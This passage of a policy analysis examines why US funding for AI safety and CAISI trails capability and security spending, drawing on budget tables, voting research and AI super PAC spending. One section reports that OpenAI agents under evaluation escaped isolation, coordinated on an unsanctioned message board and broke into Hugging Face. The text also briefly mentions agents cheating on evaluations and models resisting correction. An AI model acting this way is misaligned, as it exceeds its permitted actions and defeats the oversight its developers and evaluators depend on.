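Only the fourth clearly includes testing whether an American system is dangerous to its own users or to the public.

The word "demonstrable" excludes more than it seems to. A tester can demonstrate today that a model helps somebody write malicious code, but it is harder to demonstrate, before a much stronger model exists, whether that model would resist its developers' attempts to correct it. Research on loss of control is largely about such cases. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" in the duty to examine adversaries' systems. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to study the same behavior in American models, and some of its work comes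 close, including its research blog's coverage of AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

Britain made a similar change a few months earlier. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept its alignment team and later that year opened a grant fund for alignment research, so a testing body can take a security name and still do alignment research. The American office does less of this research because its mandate and funding are both directed at other work.

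### What the American office stopped doing

When it was called the AI Safety Institute, the office and its British counterpart published a joint test of a then-unreleased model. The office also drafted guidelines for developers, and the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

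CAISI still publishes some work, although ABC News reported in November 2026 that the office had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking in August why CAISI's reports on how safely AI systems performed were no longer public. NIST lists a newer draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, with comments open until February 2027. It also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and an item on GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

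Since the 2025 renaming, the assessments that CAISI lists by model name have all been of Chinese systems, made by DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAISI still tests American models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, and said that CAISI had renegotiated older agreements to match Lutnick's directives. But the public can read very little about what CAISI found in its tests of American models, while the flaws of Chinese models are public.

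### Whether the label brings money

If a security label attracts funding, labeled programs should grow faster than similar programs without one. The best test case is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on chips. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, put its 2026 funding increase at 25 percent. The bureau's spending counts as neither capability nor safety spending, because it denies computing power to a rival and funds no research or testing.

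| Program | 2025 ($ millions) | 2026 ($ millions) | 2027 proposal ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control bureau | About 188 | 235 | 414 (Senate committee) |
| NIST AI, including CAISI | 51 | 56 | 73 (president) |
| NIST quantum science | 62 | 90 | 62 (president) |
| NIST biotechnology | 41 | 57 | 38 (president) |
| Alignment and interpretability | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

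The bureau's budget would more than double in two years. The administration called the proposed investment "the largest in the bureau's history" in the U.S. Government budget for fiscal 2027. Not all of the money is for AI, because the bureau also investigates whether imports threaten national security, a finding that can legally justify tariffs. Still, no safety program has had an increase on this scale.

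The NIST rows are a better test because one agency made the same argument for all three programs. NIST describes AI, quantum science and biotechnology as the technologies in the "battle for global leadership". The administration asked to raise AI funding by $16 million, cut quantum science funding by 32 percent and cut biotechnology funding by 35 percent. The increase for CAISI is the only program increase in NIST's 2027 request. The year before, Congress added $28 million for quantum science, $16 million for biotechnology and $5 million for AI. Competition with China can't explain why the White House and Congress favored different programs, because both used it to justify all three.

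A security label can also fail to protect an agency's budget. The administration proposed cutting $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the White House budget office accused of having been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", MeriTalk reported. Lutnick had also used the word "censorship" about the standards that the old AI Safety Institute stood for, but the administration asked for more money for that office after it took a new name and vocabulary. The administration seems to have based these requests on whether the president's appointees regarded an office as on their side.

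The request also favored other large security programs. Government Executive (2026) reported a proposed 12 percent increase, to $32.8 billion, for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, and a proposed $993 million cut for NIST. The contrast is smaller than it appears, because $663 million of the NIST cut is earmarks that expire anyway. The cut to NIST's continuing programs is about $330 million.

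The official research tables don't separate NSF's safety grants or DARPA's AI assurance work from the rest of the agencies' AI research, so there is no funding trend to compare for alignment and interpretability. If assurance funding were growing quickly, that would be the strongest evidence that research close to alignment can get funded when it is labeled as security work.

University researchers who study alignment depend heavily on NSF, so their funding follows that of general science. The president asked to cut NSF by more than half in 2027, but the Senate committee proposed $8.8 billion, about the same as in 2026. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the mechanical engineering society ASME, describes bipartisan support in Congress for maintaining research funding. Science funding can evidently hold steady without a security label,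 though it hasn't grown like the export-control bureau's.

Capability programs can also use the security label, and their requests need less rewriting to fit it. NIST agreed with MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, to set up an "AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity". NIST's acting director said the agreement would help American companies make high-value products more efficiently. This is capability spending, and a factory that uses AI to raise its output is only loosely connected to security.

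### Whether the security framing is right

The security case for testing is sound as well as useful in a budget hearing. Testers need people who know how nerve agents are made to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make one, and much of that knowledge is inside defense and intelligence agencies. Chinese open-weight models also pose a safety problem, because nobody can recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. Testing whether such a model would help someone make a biological weapon is safety work, even if NIST describes it as competition.

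The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes innovation policy, made a security case for funding CAISI. It estimated that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, about the cost of one F-35A fighter. That is three times the 2027 request and about a tenth of what NIST spends on all its laboratories. The security argument probably helps CAISI most by inviting comparison with the Pentagon's budget, next to which $84 million looks trivial, instead of with the rest of NIST, where it looks extravagant.

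The objection is that the same argument encourages a race. Suppose the United States and China can each take one more step in AI capability. A country that gets ahead gains 5 points, and the other loses 5. Each step by either country also raises the risk of an accident in which both would lose 3 points.

| | China holds back | China steps |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −8, China 2 |
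| **United States steps** | US 2, China −8 | US −6, China −6 |

Each country does better by stepping, whatever the other does, so both step and both end up at −6. Suppose safety research cuts the accident harm of each step from 3 to 1. Both countries still step, but each ends up at −2 instead of −6. The United States and China each gain 4 points, so the gap between them stays the same, and an official who judged programs only by "dominance over foreign competitors" would value the research at zero.

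The numbers are invented, and real governments care about more than relative position. But the example shows a drawback of rewriting a safety request as a competition request. This approach works well for tests that expose a rival's weaknesses but badly for research that makes everyone's systems safer. It also makes it awkward for a test to find an American model too dangerous to release, since the delay works against the goal NIST gave as the reason for the money.

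Knowing a rival's position may make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and found that the teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. CAISI, which has a duty to track Chinese progress, supplies that kind of information. The information could also calm the race if it showed that China was further behind than people feared, so its effect in practice isn't obvious.

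Supporters of the security view reasonably reply that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and test without falling behind. This reply depends on the leading country choosing to do so. Nothing in CAISI's mandate provides for this, because the center's tests are voluntary and it cannot delay a release.

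## Looking for voters and groups who want prevention funded

The fourth explanation is that voters seldom reward a politician for preventing a disaster, so politicians spend the money on other things. Nearly all the evidence comes from floods, storms and fires, which happen often enough for researchers to compare government spending in a place with how people there then voted.

### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

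*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) made that comparison for about 3,100 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster (to compensate a farmer for a lost crop, for example), from preparedness, such as flood control or firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

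Their main equation estimates how each kind of spending changed the vote for the president's party in a county:

vote = county + year + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote + error

The vote is measured as a percentage, and damage and spending as logarithms of dollars per resident over the three years before the election. The county and year terms control for anything permanent about a county or common to the whole country in one year. The model therefore estimates the effect of a county getting more damage or spending than it usually did, compared with other counties at the same election.

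The estimate for relief was 0.454 and highly significant. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. By the paper's estimate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra then tried to find out why. Voters ignored even the projects that a president started and finished within one term, so the main reason is probably not that the wrong president gets the credit. Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters notice only recent spending. The clearest difference was that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris won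 none. Voters may therefore be rewarding personal payments more than relief as such, and AI testing won't provide those payments.

The paper is also known for its estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. The calculation has four steps:

1. One percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth $49.4 million.
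3. One percent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which gives $7.37 saved per dollar within one cycle.
4. A levee keeps working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less today. With 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, each four-year cycle's saving is worth the previous one divided by 1.17 × 1.26. The whole series adds up to about twice the first figure, or $15.

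The $15 figure is imprecise, though people tend to quote it as exact. The standard error in the first step alone implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the best project still unfunded would return somewhat less. Nobody has comparable damage records for AI, so an advocate can't apply the figure to CAISI's budget.

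The votes in the study are for president, but Congress writes the budget. Healy and Malhotra also took a preliminary look at Senate races, though their estimates were too imprecise to show whether senators fare any better.

### How rational voters could punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that fully rational voters could also cause politicians to underspend on prevention. In their formal model, voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they reelect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

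A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 percent of politicians are honest and spend heavily on prevention only when the country needs it, which is half the time. The other 20 percent always spend heavily, because they steer contracts to friends and care more about that than about another term. Voters see the spending but can't judge the need. The chance that a heavy spender is honest is

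(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67 percent.

A replacement would have an 80 percent chance of being honest, so voters do better by voting out an incumbent who spends heavily on prevention. Honest incumbents expect this, and those who want another term stop spending even when the need is real. Heavy spending then becomes an even stronger sign that an incumbent is dishonest. Voters know they are getting too little prevention, but they have no reason to replace the current incumbent for it, because a new one would face the same choice.

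If this is the mechanism, telling voters that prevention is valuable won't help, because they already know that. They need a way to check whether a particular program was worth the money. That is hard to do for CAISI, because outsiders can read so little of what it finds.

### Later studies that find demand for prevention

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from how they voted. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) asked people directly, in surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When the 2021 respondents had to choose between prevention and relief, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention.

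The most relevant part is an experiment in which each respondent rated, in turn, four versions of a hypothetical governor running for reelection: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had not, one who had increased spending on relief, and one who had not. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that the governors who increased spending had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it. The electoral benefit of increasing prevention spending was 3.3 times that of increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and by 1.5 points with more relief spending.

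Some of the answers also suggest that corruption isn't the main worry. Gilens and colleagues offered respondents ten reasons to favor relief, including the risk that officials would misspend prevention money, and several of the other reasons were more popular. This makes crooked contracts a less persuasive explanation, though it doesn't refute Gailmard and Patty's model, which concerns how voters judge an incumbent whose motives they can't observe.

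To check whether people vote in line with their answers, Gilens and colleagues looked up state ballot measures on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved 9 of the 11 (82 percent) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of such measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 percent, so prevention measures probably do about as well as others. A separate experiment, *Prevention or relief?* (2026), also found no general preference for relief. Its participants favored prevention when the people affected had not cooperated with government policies.

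The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because everyone in the governor experiment learns exactly what the governor spent and on what, while hardly anyone in a real county knows what the government spent on flood control. Relief is more visible because it follows an event that has been on the news for a week. Healy and Malhotra offer one suggestive case of visible prevention. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favorable to Democrats there than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the counties could explain this.

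Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short concludes that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. That conclusion seems fair for floods and epidemics, but an AI catastrophe is harder to picture, and none of these experiments covered one.

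### Concern, priority and willingness to pay

Polls on AI in 2026 measured several different attitudes, and people often quote one as evidence of another.

In a March NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A larger share of Americans, seven in ten, told Gallup in May that they would oppose an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported big majorities against local data centers in its exit polls.

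Whether voters rate AI as a priority depends on how the pollster asks. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained more in importance than any other issue, but Rogelberg reports that it still ranked 29th of 39. After the November election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Reason based the headline of *It was a data center election after all* (2026) on exit polls of this kind.

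The two figures are compatible because a voter who picks the cost of living as the one issue that decided their vote can also rate data centers a major factor when asked about them separately. The 1 percent figure better indicates how many people would switch sides over AI alone, and the 56 percent figure indicates how many might listen to a candidate who raises it. Neither measures concern about AI safety alone, because the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, and much of the anger about data centers is over electricity bills.

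Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people would pay for AI safety. Buchanan's respondents wanted a crackdown on AI companies, as well as on health insurers and drug makers, but the rules and penalties in a crackdown cost taxpayers very little. The cost of safety spending is unlikely to put anyone off, since even the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs comes to about 25 cents per American. It is much less clear whether the spending would change anyone's vote. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the governor experiment with a member of Congress who funded AI testing by cutting something else.

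### The groups that asked for money

Weak demand among individual voters would matter less if organized groups asked for prevention funding on their behalf. Olson's theory predicts that few such groups will form, and people who explain the funding gap often go further and claim that AI safety has no organized constituency.

The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation sent to House appropriators on April 21, 2026 is evidence against that claim. It went to the chairs and senior Democrats of the full committee and of the subcommittee that funds NIST. Its 26 signers were:

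- **Advocacy, research and policy groups (17):** Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Agentic Futures Initiative, AI Commons, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, EleutherAI, FAR.AI, ForHumanity, Inclusive Abundance Action, the Institute for Progress, New America's Open Technology Institute, Public Knowledge, the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future Society, Third Way and the Transformative Futures Institute
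- **Companies and trade associations (6):** Imbue, Leela AI, Trustible, Workday, the Alliance for Digital Innovation and the Software & Information Industry Association
- **Universities (3):** Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and Duquesne's Grefenstette Center for Ethics in Technology

Several of these groups exist because their founders worry about catastrophic risk, but little in the letter shows this. The signers argue that funding NIST's work on "AI innovation, interpretability, testing, security, and evaluation" is critical to keeping America's edge. They also mention measuring risks and protecting the public from harm, but the word "safety" appears only in one signer's name. They evidently concluded, as NIST did in its own budget request, that appropriators would rather hear about competitiveness.

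The signers have little of what usually impresses a member of Congress. A few are large employers, but most are small nonprofits without members in every district, and no union or veterans' group signed. The letter also had little visible effect. In May the House committee approved a bill that gave NIST's own laboratories $3.8 million less than the president had requested. Appropriators may have settled most of the amounts before the letter arrived, so this is weak evidence about the effect of an earlier letter that specifies a sum.

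### Two super PAC networks

Far more money went into elections. Two networks of super PACs formed around AI, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. Gage describes the networks' donors, aims and November results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
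|---|---|---|
| **Main donors** | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers |
| **Aim** | One federal law that overrides state AI laws, with light regulation | Binding rules for frontier developers |
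| **November results** | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. But the condition also frees the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on campaigns.

AI safety has organized supporters. By late June, groups favoring stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, Rogelberg reported. By November 6, the totals were $44.4 million and $27.9 million, according to Gage, whose $44.4 million figure includes two newer groups with somewhat different aims. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together has a veteran of the 2024 Harris campaign among its leaders. Both attack candidates close to the AI industry.

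The safety side's spending lead in the primaries came from a single race, though. In New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, safety groups spent about $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Subtracting that race from the June totals leaves roughly $9 million for the safety side and $14 million for the industry side.

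Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future had paid to defeat a candidate whose replacement held much the same policy. The safety groups also got a winner who supported their policy, but Lasher had been expected to win and had campaigned on AI safety without their money. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, election results don't show its full effect.

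After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest bet was on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records.

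The November results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and flipped more than 40 House seats. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost, but nine of them were Republicans. Public First's record is more informative because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. Some headlines also described a $250 million defeat, but White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, included cryptocurrency money in that total, and most of the total was cryptocurrency money.

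### Asking for rules instead of research money

Public First and its allies campaign for regulation. In Gage's summary of what each faction believes, one side wants binding rules for frontier developers and the other wants a single federal law. The summary doesn't include research funding among the aims of any faction that spent money on the elections. The $19 million for Bores, a candidate known for a law that regulates developers, was nearly twice CAISI's maximum funding for 2026.

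This is a reasonable choice for people who think the danger is close, since a rule binds a company now and a grant may produce a useful result in five years. Promising to stand up to AI companies also makes a better advertisement than promising to raise a line in NIST's budget. But rules give developers a reason to fight back, while almost nobody would spend money to defeat a $20 million increase for CAISI. The safety movement has put most of its election money into the fight over rules, where its opponents have the most money.

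The two efforts overlap. Brad Carson, who speaks for Public First, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organized the April letter. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that AI safety has organized and well-funded supporters but few of them have made appropriations a priority.

Members of Congress are also less divided on AI safety than on data center construction. Newsweek rated every sitting member on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on AI safety, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A request for testing funds can still find supporters in both parties if it avoids the debate over data centers.

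### Whether the Hugging Face break-in moved any money

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". If legislatures fund prevention once a danger becomes visible, the break-in should lead to some funding for AI safety.

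In Healy and Malhotra's data, disaster damage in a county had no significant effect on preparedness spending there. There were large exceptions. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control, and California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control in their own state. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, federal grants to fire departments, mostly for terrorism preparedness, raised preparedness spending to $3.55 per American in the years before the 2004 election. Without those grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. The money went to preventing a repeat of the last disaster, while preparation for other kinds shrank. If that pattern holds, a break-in by AI agents would increase funding for network security first, then for testing AI for cyberattack skill, and last, if at all, for alignment research.

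So far Congress has responded to the Hugging Face break-in mainly with questions. In August members began asking why CAISI's reports on how safely AI systems performed were no longer public. The main proposals to strengthen CAISI predate the break-in. The Senate bill and the House committee's text to authorize it date from February and June, and the administration had already requested a larger budget for it, so the requested increase was not a response to the break-in.

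Most of the funding is undecided. The House committee approved its 2027 bill in May, but NIST and NSF have been running on stopgap funding since October. By early December, Congress had not settled 2027 funding for CAISI or for NSF, which funds university alignment research and is covered by the same bill. Before the break-in, the administration had proposed cutting $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If Congress rejects that cut, members may call the rejection a response to the July break-in, but they could have had other reasons.

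California responded with a lawsuit and no appropriation. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit, like a moratorium on data centers, lets officials show that they are acting against a company without finding money for research.

Five months is too soon to call the test a failure, since the money for levees after Katrina came the following year. But public attention may not last much longer than that. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference in questions exaggerates the drop, but Healy and Malhotra still take it as a sign that concern faded.

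The final 2027 bill will show more clearly whether Congress responded to the break-in. Roughly $27 million had already been requested for CAISI before July, so only money above that, or report language that mentions the break-in, would be good evidence of a response. But if another stopgap runs into February or March, a Democratic Congress will finish the bill, without Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, who lost her seat in November. An increase could then be due to the new majority as easily as to the attack.

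## Testing rival explanations

The White House proposed nearly tripling CAISI's funding for 2027. This complicates the explanations so far, which all depend on lobbying, local jobs and voters influencing legislators. If Congress mostly approves what the president requests, those pressures matter much less. There may also be explanations that don't involve lobbying. Budgets may change slowly, qualified researchers may be scarce, legislators may doubt the risk, or the imbalance may be justified.

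### Whether the president or Congress decides

If the executive explains the funding gap, the amounts Congress enacts should follow the president's requests. If organized recipients of the funding explain it, congressional resistance to the president should be greatest where those recipients are strongest.

Congress largely rejected the president's proposed science cuts for fiscal 2026. The administration wanted to cut NSF by about $5.2 billion. According to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025), the House bill gave NSF $3.1 billion more than the president requested, and the Senate bill gave it a total of $9 billion. Congress enacted $8.75 billion, so the president got less than a tenth of the cut he wanted. Many science agencies ended up with roughly flat funding, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies,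 Again* (2026), and the administration then proposed similar cuts for 2027.

The House committee's bills for 2027 also depart from the request. The NSF figures below come from *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science societies. The other figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Account | 2026 enacted ($ millions) | 2027 request ($ millions) | 2027 House committee ($ millions) |
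|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8,250 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| Advanced computing, within the Office of Science | 1,116 | 1,104 | 1,175 |
| New AI and quantum office | None | 1,200 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons activities | 20,378 | 27,441 | 22,069 |

The House committee accepted a little over a third of the requested cut to NSF and about a quarter of the requested increase for nuclear weapons, and it turned the cut to the Office of Science into an increase. The Senate committee departed further from the request, proposing a modest increase for NSF (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate's number is probably the better forecast, since the previous year's final figures were closer to the Senate's, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*.

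The interest-group account explains why the House treated the Office of Science better than NSF. The office runs ten national laboratories, each a large employer in one place, while NSF spreads its money in small amounts across many places. The laboratories' supporters are also organized. In its *FY27 Energy Science Coalition Appropriation Recommendation*, the Energy Sciences Coalition asked for $9.5 billion, 15 percent more than the office received in 2026. But this comparison covers only two agencies, and House Republicans may have had other reasons to prefer one of them.

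The executive has more power over how an agency divides its money. In 2025, under a full-year stopgap law, the Energy Department raised funding for isotope research and production by 30 percent and cut funding for workforce development by 22 percent, both within the Office of Science, according to AIP's *The Week of July 7, 2025* (2025). Democrats who oversee the department's budget said its spending plan was "in defiance" of the law, mainly because of its changes to solar and wind energy funding.

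CAISI is exposed to this kind of decision because report language sets a ceiling on its funding but no floor, and the Commerce Department sets its mandate. The administration is therefore largely responsible for what CAISI works on, while Congress is largely responsible for how small its funding is and how weakly that funding is protected.

### Why the House refused the AI and quantum office

The $1.2 billion office in the table would have run the Genesis Mission, a large capability program with the president's support, but the House committee gave the office no funding. At first sight, this counts against the claim that Congress favors capability.

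The committee never explained the refusal. The Congressional Research Service found that the committee's report does not mention the office, so its motive has to be inferred from the rest of the bill.

Hostility to AI is an unlikely explanation. The committee gave the advanced computing program, which runs the laboratories' supercomputers, $59 million more than in 2026. It also treated fusion the same way as AI. It refused $10 million for a new Office of Fusion, saying an existing office should handle commercialization, but gave fusion research $45 million more than the president requested.

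Protecting existing laboratories is a better explanation. The Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 request offered more supercomputers but less research in most of the Office of Science's scientific divisions, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). Biological and environmental research would have lost 54 percent. The new office would have paid for several supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Two of the ten laboratories would therefore have gained a great deal, while the cuts would have reached many more. For the second year in a row, House Republicans also sought an increase for the Office of Science against the administration's wishes (Zhang, 2025).

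The source of the money mattered too. The House Science Committee describes the $1.2 billion as "reallocated" from the Office of Science, but the Congressional Research Service traces it to unspent balances of the 2021 infrastructure law. Both have some basis, because the administration wanted to fund the new office from the old balances while cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. Other programs also competed for those balances. AIP's *The Week of Dec 1, 2025* (2025) reports that the Senate's 2026 draft had already used infrastructure money to soften cuts to energy research. For 2027 the House committee refused another transfer of $3.5 billion for coal, gas and other power plants, and instead moved $2.675 billion to small nuclear reactors. One of the two reactor projects it named is at Clinch River in Tennessee, the same state as Oak Ridge.

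The refusal therefore looks more like an effort to protect established recipients than opposition to funding AI capability. It also did little to stop the Genesis Mission. AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026) reported that in May, weeks after the committee's vote, the Energy Department was recruiting experts to review applications for the mission's funding. The refusal is also not final, since the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its own energy bill until November 12.

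A new safety office would meet the same resistance with fewer allies. The House committee left out the AI and quantum office even though the president supported it and two national laboratories were waiting for the equipment.

### Budgets that change by small steps

CAISI may be small simply because it is new. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) that nobody can weigh every program against every other each year. Officials and legislators therefore treat last year's amount as a base and argue over small changes to it. In 1966 Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster tested this idea on 56 nondefense agencies. Their simplest version has two equations:

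request = β × last year's appropriation + error

appropriation = α × this year's request + error

If an agency always asks for 10 percent more than it got the year before (β = 1.10) and Congress always grants 97 percent of the request (α = 0.97), the agency's budget grows by 6.7 percent a year. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would take about 33 years to reach the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. If funding for capability research grew at the same rate, a 50 to 1 ratio of capability to safety funding would not change.

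The theory explains well why an imbalance lasts, but not how it began. It also predicts that new capability programs start small, and some do. The shared computing resource for academics got $30 million in 2026, and the AI and quantum office may get nothing. But a single law took the chip factory grants from no money to $39 billion, about 1,300 times what the computing resource got. Both programs were new, but the factory grants had a handful of large corporate recipients, so the difference supports the interest-group account.

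The House has proposed cutting NSF's budget by 20 percent, which ASME calls unprecedented. COSSA lists a cut of only 10 percent for NSF's main research account, but the House would also move NSF's education programs into that account. The cut is 21 percent of what the research and education accounts now receive together. Much of the university research that AI depends on would lose money, so Congress doesn't protect everything that helps capability.

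Within the smaller total, though, the committee favors AI. In its report, it "directs" NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing, but only "encourages" the agency to support research on AI's effects on society. The committee also tells the National Institute of Justice to help set up a center for detecting AI-generated evidence, which is a new safety program under the broad count, but adds no money for it.

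Later work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones fits AI budgets better than the theory of steady growth does. They found that most budgets barely change from year to year, but that very large jumps happen more often than a bell curve would predict. The theory that budgets change in small steps describes CAISI's budget between jumps. Lobbying, security arguments and public attention help explain which programs get large increases.

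### Whether researchers and projects are scarce

Some people argue that government could not effectively spend much more on AI safety because too few researchers know how to do the work. If so, grant programs should attract few good applications and fund most of them, and agencies should have trouble spending the money they get.

Limited evidence from grant programs suggests that a shortage of researchers isn't what holds down safety funding. Britain's AI Security Institute received hundreds of applications for the first round of its alignment grants and funded 60 projects. Some rejected proposals were surely weak, so the count doesn't show how many more deserved money. In the United States, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program offered about $20 million over two years. At $800,000 a grant, that would pay for only 25 projects, too few to show where the supply of researchers runs out.

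CAISI's plans don't require many people. NIST's request works out to about $470,000 for each of 34 new positions. At that rate, the full $84 million would pay for about 180 people. The country very likely has 180 people who could test AI models, but many of them may well turn down a federal salary when AI companies pay several times as much.

AI safety has no obvious shortage of problems to work on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists several that governments would need to solve before they could restrain AI development. Inspectors have no reliable way to confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Methods for telling whether a chip is training a model or only running one need to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Barnett wants governments to assign such work to their own laboratories, pay universities and private groups for it, or require it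 of chipmakers. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors halting frontier development.

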